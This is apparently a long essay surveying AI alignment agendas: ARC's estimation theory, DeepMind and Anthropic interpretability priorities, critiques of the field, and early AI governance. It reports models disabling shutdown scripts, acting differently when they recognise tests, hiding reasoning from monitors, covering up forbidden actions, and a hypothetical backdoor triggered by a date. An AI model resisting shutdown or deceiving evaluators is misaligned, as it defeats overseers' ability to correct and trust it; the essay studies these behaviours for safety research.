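According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC has dropped most of the many possible solutions considered in the 2021 report and now works on explanations. If the bank had a precise explanation of why the footage normally looks fine (the money is in the vault and the camera is recording it), it could check whether tonight's footage looks fine for the same reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

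ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be about as large as the network and perhaps as hard to follow, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to take the explanation as input and use it to answer questions. ARC also believes that whenever a computation does something surprising, there is a structural reason that someone could write down. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

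Explanations might also help estimate the probability of rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could try millions of ordinary inputs without seeing anything wrong.

### The matching sampling principle

The visitor thought that eliciting latent knowledge made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments. ARC had no benchmark for judging its methods until 2025, when it adopted the goal of estimating a network's average output by analysing its weights, at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

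Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) connects this goal to safety through a scheme in which a developer builds a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI systems that investigate each output, and trains a model to make the detector fire as rarely as possible. This requires knowing how often the detector fires. Suppose it fires only when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and the developer can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The chance of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating the chance of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

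The matching sampling principle says that something similar is always possible. For any network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for any weights θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, such that G meets three conditions at every error tolerance ε:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
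- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it has not checked resemble those it has.

In this form the principle is too easy to satisfy, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, c, which works like a question about the network, and requires the same π to make G accurate on average over random c. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so the principle is not quite a mathematical conjecture, but ARC's researchers think they agree well enough on particular cases to work with it.

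ARC supports this belief with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A quick analysis suggests that its average output is 0.5, but the real average is 0.49, and it would take about 10,000 random runs to notice the difference. Perhaps different parts of the circuit are correlated because they reuse the same inputs, in which case π can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that percentage, but π can list the bits that matter, and G can then check all 1,024 combinations.

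An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle says that a second algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, with about as much compute as the training itself (an alignment tax of 100%). ARC thinks the explanation has to be built from the training process because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs.

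### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview of the agenda, uses an example from number theory to show how a mechanistic estimator differs from sampling. The task is to estimate what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and let S be the average of λ over these numbers.

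Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, so the values of λ add up to 40. Assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, the researcher estimates S as 40/1,000 = 0.04 and concludes that 52% of all the numbers, about 558 million, are even cases.

The mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so its initial estimate of S is zero. Checking 1,000 numbers reveals λ only for those numbers, and the expected value for the other billion stays at zero. The new estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which corresponds to λ being +1 for half of all the numbers plus 20.

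If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true S will typically be within about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, of zero. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times as much. But if 52% of the numbers were even cases, the mechanistic estimator would still estimate about 50% and be badly wrong. ARC holds that the excess would then have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

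When the overview appeared, mathematicians had proved the first assumption but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026. It follows that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as a sum of N coin flips would. The estimate of S needs only this bound, which does not rule out subtler correlations between the values at neighbouring numbers. The estimator could rely on the assumption before this proof existed, and ARC wants to automate that kind of reasoning.

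### Results on random networks

ARC hopes to watch a model's training, record structure as it appears, and give that structure to an estimator as advice. Developers would then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. Most of ARC's results so far concern the estimator, in cases where there is no learned structure.

The most developed result is for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks with random, untrained weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output over random inputs. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics for each layer's values from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. It tracks means,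 variances and covariances, as well as higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

They proved that for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², if ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial function, but in experiments the method also worked with the functions developers normally use. On networks of width 256, it was around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate when there were four. With eight, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

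The method did especially well on rare events, which are the ones that matter for safety. Drawing n samples gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in n. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%.

Trained networks are much harder. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggested this might be because their guarantees cover only random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Christiano has said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He would consider explaining the networks in AlgZoo a huge milestone. ARC trained these networks on small tasks, such as finding the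 second-largest number in a list. One of the networks has only 432 parameters, while the largest commercial models have trillions.

ARC's overview is frank about the rest of the plan:

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | Proofs and successful experiments |
| Finding structure and turning it into advice | "Half-baked thoughts", with no non-trivial example fully understood |
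| Real-world data | Very little work, though the questions are now concrete |
| Deciding what to align a model to | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

The last row matters because anomaly detection was meant to solve the camera problem that ARC started with. The overview's author could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

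ARC has also invited outsiders to improve its estimators through a public contest. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a second round, again with random networks, this time 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The round closed on 17 October 2026. On 12 November, the overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog, and ARC had announced no breakthrough on trained networks there.

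### What Christiano's estimate depends on

Christiano had left ARC to work on AI safety for the US government, where he became technical lead of the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, while still advising the government one day a week. *Returning to ARC* gives his reasons and asks readers to apply for jobs there. The post probably dates from the summer, since it treats GPT-5.6 as a current model and does not mention his joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

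He describes most alignment researchers as trying to make training produce better-behaved models, stop AI systems from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He thinks this is good work but that all these methods could fail at once. Capable models may learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Monitoring fails when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after an AI points it out. Detection may reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

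He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals require ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't. He expected ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

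A 10% chance of removing a 20% risk entirely would be worth 2 percentage points, and Christiano's figure is about one fifth of that. The difference has to account for how much of the risk ARC's success would remove and how much that success depends on ARC doing the work now. If success halved the risk, and 40% of the chance of success depended on the present work, the benefit would be 20% × 10% × 50% × 40% = 0.4 points. Other combinations would also fit, because Christiano did not give figures for these two factors and included some smaller benefits in his total.

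The 10% estimate depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. If the same holds for gradient descent, then when a search can find a trillion-parameter model, a similar search should be able to find its explanation. Christiano called this second bet much riskier and put its odds at less than 50–50.

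If the first bet has a 90% chance of being right and the second 40%, the chance that both are right is 36%. For the total to be 10%, everything else, including handling real data and finishing in time, must have a 28% chance of going well. That 28% seems high for a group that has not yet explained a network with a few hundred parameters.

Christiano's own forecasts suggest that ARC has little time. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought AI might fully automate AI research in several months to several years. ARC hopes to speed up its research by automating it, and was hiring someone to lead that effort. But the more of this research AI can do, the less reason there is to do it now rather than later.

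The estimate also depends on where the risk lies. Christiano thinks much of it comes from the 70–80% of cases where existing methods could work in principle but developers use them badly. He told a commenter that the potential to get more out of those methods was one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. A new method might help in these cases, but a developer that neglects cheap monitoring may also neglect a technique that doubles the cost of training.

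### The case for starting before existing methods fail

Christiano argues against delaying this work until existing methods begin to fail. More people would work on the problem then, with better AI to help them, so waiting might appeal even to someone who accepts these numbers, but he expects that period to be chaotic. Efforts to slow AI down would probably delay it by months or years, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. Immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. AI systems would speed up a great deal of work, but their conceptual research might still look good without being right, and people would have to decide quickly what to trust. Starting a large project from scratch would be especially hard.

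He also doubts that people would learn much from seeing the methods fail. In 2016 he expected AI systems to be large neural networks combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and trained by reinforcement learning. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026 and expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. In his view, a model that tries to take over a government would be doing much the same thing as one that hacks a website for reward, only with more intelligence.

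This is a good argument against postponing all such questions until AI can help, but it also supports almost any slow theoretical project, including MIRI's. ARC's current work will help later researchers only if they can use it unfinished. They could use its estimators for random networks, which come with proofs and published code, but would get much less from its ideas about structure in trained networks.

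Christiano has a way to know when to stop, which MIRI never found. ARC's bet is specific and falsifiable, so he thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A funder who can stop after a year risks far less than one who commits to a decade. If the post dates from the summer of 2026, even the shorter period runs into early 2027, so the outcome is not yet known.

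ARC has published only parts of a stopping rule. Christiano told a commenter that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. The overview says continued failure to find good toy examples of structure would be "a huge red flag". Neither condition has a deadline, and a funder could reasonably ask for one.

### Objections from inside and outside ARC

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the agenda. By his account, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about 0%. If he is right, any benefit from ARC's work has to come from useful techniques discovered along the way. He thought it quite possible that ARC would find some.

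Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to take some facts as given. But if the explanation also assumes that the model behaves well whenever people test it, the explanation can't reveal deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to take as given.

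He was also unsure how a search for explanations would divide its effort. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. Since ARC needs to observe training from the start, a company that builds on an older model might have to train a new one from scratch.

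Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. In 2025 ARC was willing to accept some results of computation without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it means to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. Given two chess programs, ARC should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of games. It would take as given only facts about the outside world, preferably simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not settle on it. One explanation would cover the whole model, so the search would not need to divide its effort among questions about the model, though it would still have to choose which facts about the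 world to learn.

This is a substantial answer, but it makes the first step harder, as Christiano acknowledged. ARC must now explain everything a network has learned to compute. Matolcsi had said he would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks. ARC has not produced such a method, so his doubts about the first step remain.

The original camera problem also remains. A reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program would reveal if the program decided to play badly. He replied that the explanation would never describe the program as not trying, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. Likewise, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This would not work if the model took over in a way no investigation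 could detect. To deal with that, ARC would need to refer to what is really in the vault as well as what people can observe. Christiano said his ideas about this were far from complete.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, raised a broader objection in 2023. He pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and little from sophisticated theory. He expected people to solve alignment the same way and was sceptical of ARC's mathematical approach, though he respected Christiano.

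Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks building scientific understanding of AI systems should be the large majority of alignment work, and he presents ARC as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. Aschenbrenner's objection still applies to the backup, because the only method left can still fail. ARC's experiments give some support to each side. When Wu and colleagues removed two refinements derived from their theoretical analysis, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider, so the theory clearly mattered there. But in the one training task they tried, ordinary gradient descent was slightly more efficient.

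### The evaluations team that became METR

ARC also had a team whose work started from the decision AI companies faced with each new model about whether to release it. According to METR's profile of Paul Christiano, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began as an ARC project called ARC Evals. The team tested whether models had dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources and copying themselves to other computers. It tested GPT-4 in this way before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. A company could use such results immediately in deciding whether to release a model.

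According to Matolcsi, the two groups shared an organisation for convenience and their work was completely separate. METR became independent in late 2023, and its results do not depend on whether ARC's theory succeeds. If the theory did succeed, evaluators could use it to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in their tests.

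## Interpretability teams that replaced full understanding with practical tests

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, mostly by experiment. Their field is included here because two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, changed how they choose problems while keeping the same tools. Both teams once aimed to understand networks completely. DeepMind's team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and looks for ways to solve it, and Anthropic's team has moved a long way in the same direction.

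### The aim of complete reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Chris Olah as one of the first people to try systematically to open the black box of neural networks and understand all its pieces. Anyone who runs a network can read every number in it, including its activations (the values its neurons take as it processes text or an image), but it is hard to find out what the numbers mean. Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but they found that some respond to more than one, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

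The leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. From 2023, many researchers tried to separate the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of patterns, called latents, and rewrites each set of activations as the sum of a few latents. Ideally, each latent stands for a concept a person can name. ARC's planned explanations are more ambitious, since an algorithm would have to be able to use them to estimate a model's behaviour.

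DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how few latents they used and how closely their reconstructions matched the original activations, and it found designs that scored better. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admitted that they had not known how to interpret the better scores. A perfect match would have been wonderful but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered.

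### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on messages with and without harmful intent, then fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups.

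The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar messages. An ordinary probe uses thousands of numbers and may pick up incidental patterns in the training examples, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the relevant concepts, which ought to carry over to new cases.

They ran the test on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open DeepMind model. They trained the probes on 4,046 messages and kept another 1,014 of the same kind for checking. Some of the harmful messages contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones put alarming text inside an innocent request, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed by reacting to vocabulary alone. The main test used 3,850 messages from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

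The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training messages. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar messages but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped it would do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed.

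Sparse autoencoders did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless messages had different formatting. Fixing this difference made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on formatting and failed on new messages. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. They tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against.

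These experiments cover only some of the uses of sparse autoencoders. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what researchers already know to look for. Smith and colleagues also could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it. They did not think their result alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had reported similar failures in making models forget information and in steering their behaviour, and the team thought a great advance would have produced clear successes more often. It deprioritised sparse autoencoder research but kept the tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. It later doubted that reconstruction scores would have let it make this decision with any confidence.

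### Proxy tasks and time limits at DeepMind

In December 2025 the team announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. Researchers now start with a way their work could help AGI go well and choose an intermediate goal, which Nanda and colleagues call a North Star. They then look for a proxy task on a current model to measure progress toward it. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

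Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with being tested. Subtracting it while the model ran, a technique called steering, raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not work better.

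Here the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to do the same with a current model. A higher rate of bad behaviour does not prove success, because subtracting the direction might have affected more than test awareness, and so could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues thought this unlikely for Sonnet but important to check.

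DeepMind's own study of shutdown needed no access to a model's internals. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that the system would shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

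Researchers can also follow their curiosity without a proxy task, provided they choose a setting likely to matter and set a time limit. DeepMind aims for two weeks. When time runs out, the researchers look for a test that would confirm what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they should normally move on, or allow themselves one extension with its own limit.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way in a project the team supervised. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over an earlier step. Perhaps the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right points. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination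 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Proxy tasks can mislead researchers. If every lie in a test set comes with an explicit thought such as "I should lie now", a lie detector can score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. Some problems have no good proxy yet, and for these Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting until models improve. Christiano instead argues for ARC's work on the grounds that people will have too little time to begin it once the problem appears.

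### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused on a long-term effort to break networks into interpretable components and explain how those components interact. It now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

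Anthropic, like DeepMind, had found it difficult to fully explain how its models work, but it also had a growing need for answers. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

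Natural language autoencoders are one of the newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the description to be true. Even so, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test and did not mention it. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool outperformed those using the baseline methods.

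The model that writes the descriptions can also make its own inferences and report thoughts that are not in the activations. Anthropic already builds production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### How a field drifts towards easy problems

A year before DeepMind's announcement, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers had drifted from the problems that mattered most to ones they could make progress on. He illustrates this with a story that doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the hard problem ARC started with. She comes to understand much better why it is hard, but gives it up for technical governance. Bob stays with an easier problem, debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each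 other before a judge. Funders can see his small results but can't easily see how much anyone's work improves humanity's chances, so they keep funding him.

Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After two years, 8 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. 80% of the remaining researchers then work on easy problems, though nobody decided that those problems were more important.

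AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert says alignment is incompatible with racing, while another holds a view that might barely allow both. The executive adopts the more convenient view, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through the company.

Wentworth thought that people also turn away from hard problems on their own. Another imaginary newcomer, Carol, realises that tampering with a sensor can make a problem undetectable. She wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds returns to something easier. She then finds a justification, such as that future AI systems will handle the rest. Wentworth expected people like Carol to find a new justification whenever they lost one. This part of the theory is hard to test,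 because an outsider can't easily tell such a justification from a sound reason for working on an easier problem, and he left the arguments about particular reasons to other essays.

One later reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS, a training programme he treats as a typical way into the field. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who observed that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. If so, the 80% in the example matters less than whether the remaining 8 people are enough to solve the hard problems.

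DeepMind's two-week limit seems to be the same filter made into a rule. Nanda and colleagues reply that a researcher who drops one approach after two weeks can try another on the same problem. Alice could work on her problem for years under that rule if her employer would accept a long run of failures.

The selection model also poorly explains why the team moved away from sparse autoencoders. That research was steadily improving results on a standard measure, the kind of tangible progress that keeps Bob working, but the team left it after checking whether the improvements were useful for anything. Wentworth's criticism applies more to the team's advice to wait when there is no good proxy task, since some of the problems he considers central may be among those that nobody knows how to test.

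### Whether proxy tasks drive out understanding

In 2026 a critic argued that DeepMind's approach would gradually stop people from trying to understand models. Working with a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, so if researchers judge both by the same task, interpretability will often lose, even when it has taught them something about how the model works. The critic expected that only projects that beat simple methods would continue, and that nobody would separately assess what researchers had learned. The critic also thought natural language autoencoders fail on both understanding and usefulness, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activations and a monitor might report thoughts the model never had. The audit results are good evidence that the autoencoders are useful, but the point about understanding is fair.

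Nanda and colleagues argue that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. The investigators also had the training data, which included some suspicious documents, so they could find the goal largely through clever text searches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut in some of their tests, and agents with natural language autoencoders could still succeed.

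In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact at all. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that several methods in development could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo accepted that such engineering might reduce risk, but only with luck. He wanted more science that would let people predict whether a method would work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

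The DeepMind team agreed that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagreed about how much. They thought too many people already did, because researchers enjoy it. However, their main example, the steering of Sonnet, began when someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey told them that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Nanda and colleagues attributed his success to early access to new models and unusually good judgement, which few of their readers would have.

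### The case for full understanding, and what would settle it

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) defended the original aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding to a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, whereas outside tests give a few clues at a time. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

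Gao also thought that researchers in the ambitious programme could measure their progress. They can delete everything outside a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly explains some behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models trained specially to be interpretable. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao could think of.

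One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because an undiscovered structure anywhere in it might invalidate the explanation. Another thought that practical methods would reach a limit sooner. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives one reason for such a limit. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a concept, training may move the concept to a direction that the probe does not cover.

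DeepMind may also have used a poor tool to judge the original aim. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was largely a misreading of the early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. He did not yet understand 2–4% of the poles. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as a single job. Knowing each neuron's job is also far from knowing how the neurons together produce an answer, and ARC has yet to explain even its tiny AlgZoo networks.

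An audit that neither side designed would be a better test than more argument. The organisers could train hidden flaws into several models, including some flaws that do not show up in the models' written reasoning, and give each team the same time and money to find them. If the teams studying circuits or neurons found flaws that probes and prompts missed, that would be strong evidence for Gao and Cammarata. The organisers could then repeat the exercise on the next generation of models without letting anyone adjust their methods. If Gao is right, methods nobody understands will fail more often on the newer models, and with less warning.

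To test Wentworth's theory, funders could record why researchers leave hard problems and compare those who leave with similar researchers who received money to stay. If those who stayed made real progress after several years, the field has been losing valuable work, but if they didn't, Alice was probably right to leave.

A poor result in the audit would be strong evidence against using ambitious methods for the safety work Anthropic wants within 18 months. It would be much weaker evidence against a programme that may need ten years, the time one of Gao's supporters thought people should allow before judging whether the research leads anywhere.

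## Early AI governance research and its lack of agreed goals

In 2017, AI governance researchers could not agree on what future decision-makers should do about AI, or on which questions to answer first. Most of the decisions they hoped to inform were years away, and they had no test of their work comparable to those in interpretability, where a team can find out within weeks whether a probe detects harmful messages.

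Early AI governance had very few researchers. Miles Brundage worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. In his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, he estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. His nearly complete list of places doing serious long-term research had eight entries. Even in 2022, Clarke guessed that only about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects.

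### Flynn's bottleneck

Carrick Flynn managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had recruited for the institute for more than a year. In September 2017 he argued that a shortage of "disentanglement research" was holding back the whole field. He meant work in areas where people have not yet settled the basic concepts, questions or methods. The researcher separates a confused problem into parts that other people can study. Flynn's model for this kind of researcher was Nick Bostrom, the FHI philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

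Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the right policy would differ between those scenarios. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial machinery did, or jump from roughly its present level to beyond human ability at nearly everything. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler each pictured AI development differently and had trouble explaining their views even to one another, partly because terms such as "AGI" were vague. With a good classification of scenarios, people could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Another commenter, Jade Leung, suggested that the finished product might be a model of one part of the field, showing the important variables and how they affect each other.

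Flynn thought that few people could do this and that the ability was only loosely related to other talents. He had tried and failed, and had seen people he considered much smarter struggle too. He could recognise good work once it was finished, but the only way he knew to tell beforehand whether someone could do it was whether they had done it before. His best advice to a beginner was to read widely, find a topic and "do magic".

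He believed that most policy work had to wait until more of this work existed. Nobody knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness might be harmful and invasive surveillance helpful. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, since it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He therefore advised most people, however talented, to build their skills and move into influential positions so they could act once the direction was clear. Brundage likewise ranked research above advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate.

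Several readers objected. One, who knew the Washington policy world, pointed out that governments would not wait. China had just published a national AI strategy and American think tanks were starting AI programmes, so if careful people held back, less careful ones would write the policies and gain the influence. Another doubted that a lack of concepts was the field's main problem. This reader thought that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical system would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes, and that AI strategy depends on institutions at least as complicated. This argument is persuasive for questions about how governments and companies behave, but less so for Garfinkel's question, because nobody had inside experience of transformative AI.

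A third reader searched the websites of FHI and MIRI for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. The request was reasonable, because Flynn was asking people to test themselves on a task he admitted he could not fully describe. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

### Dafoe's map of the field

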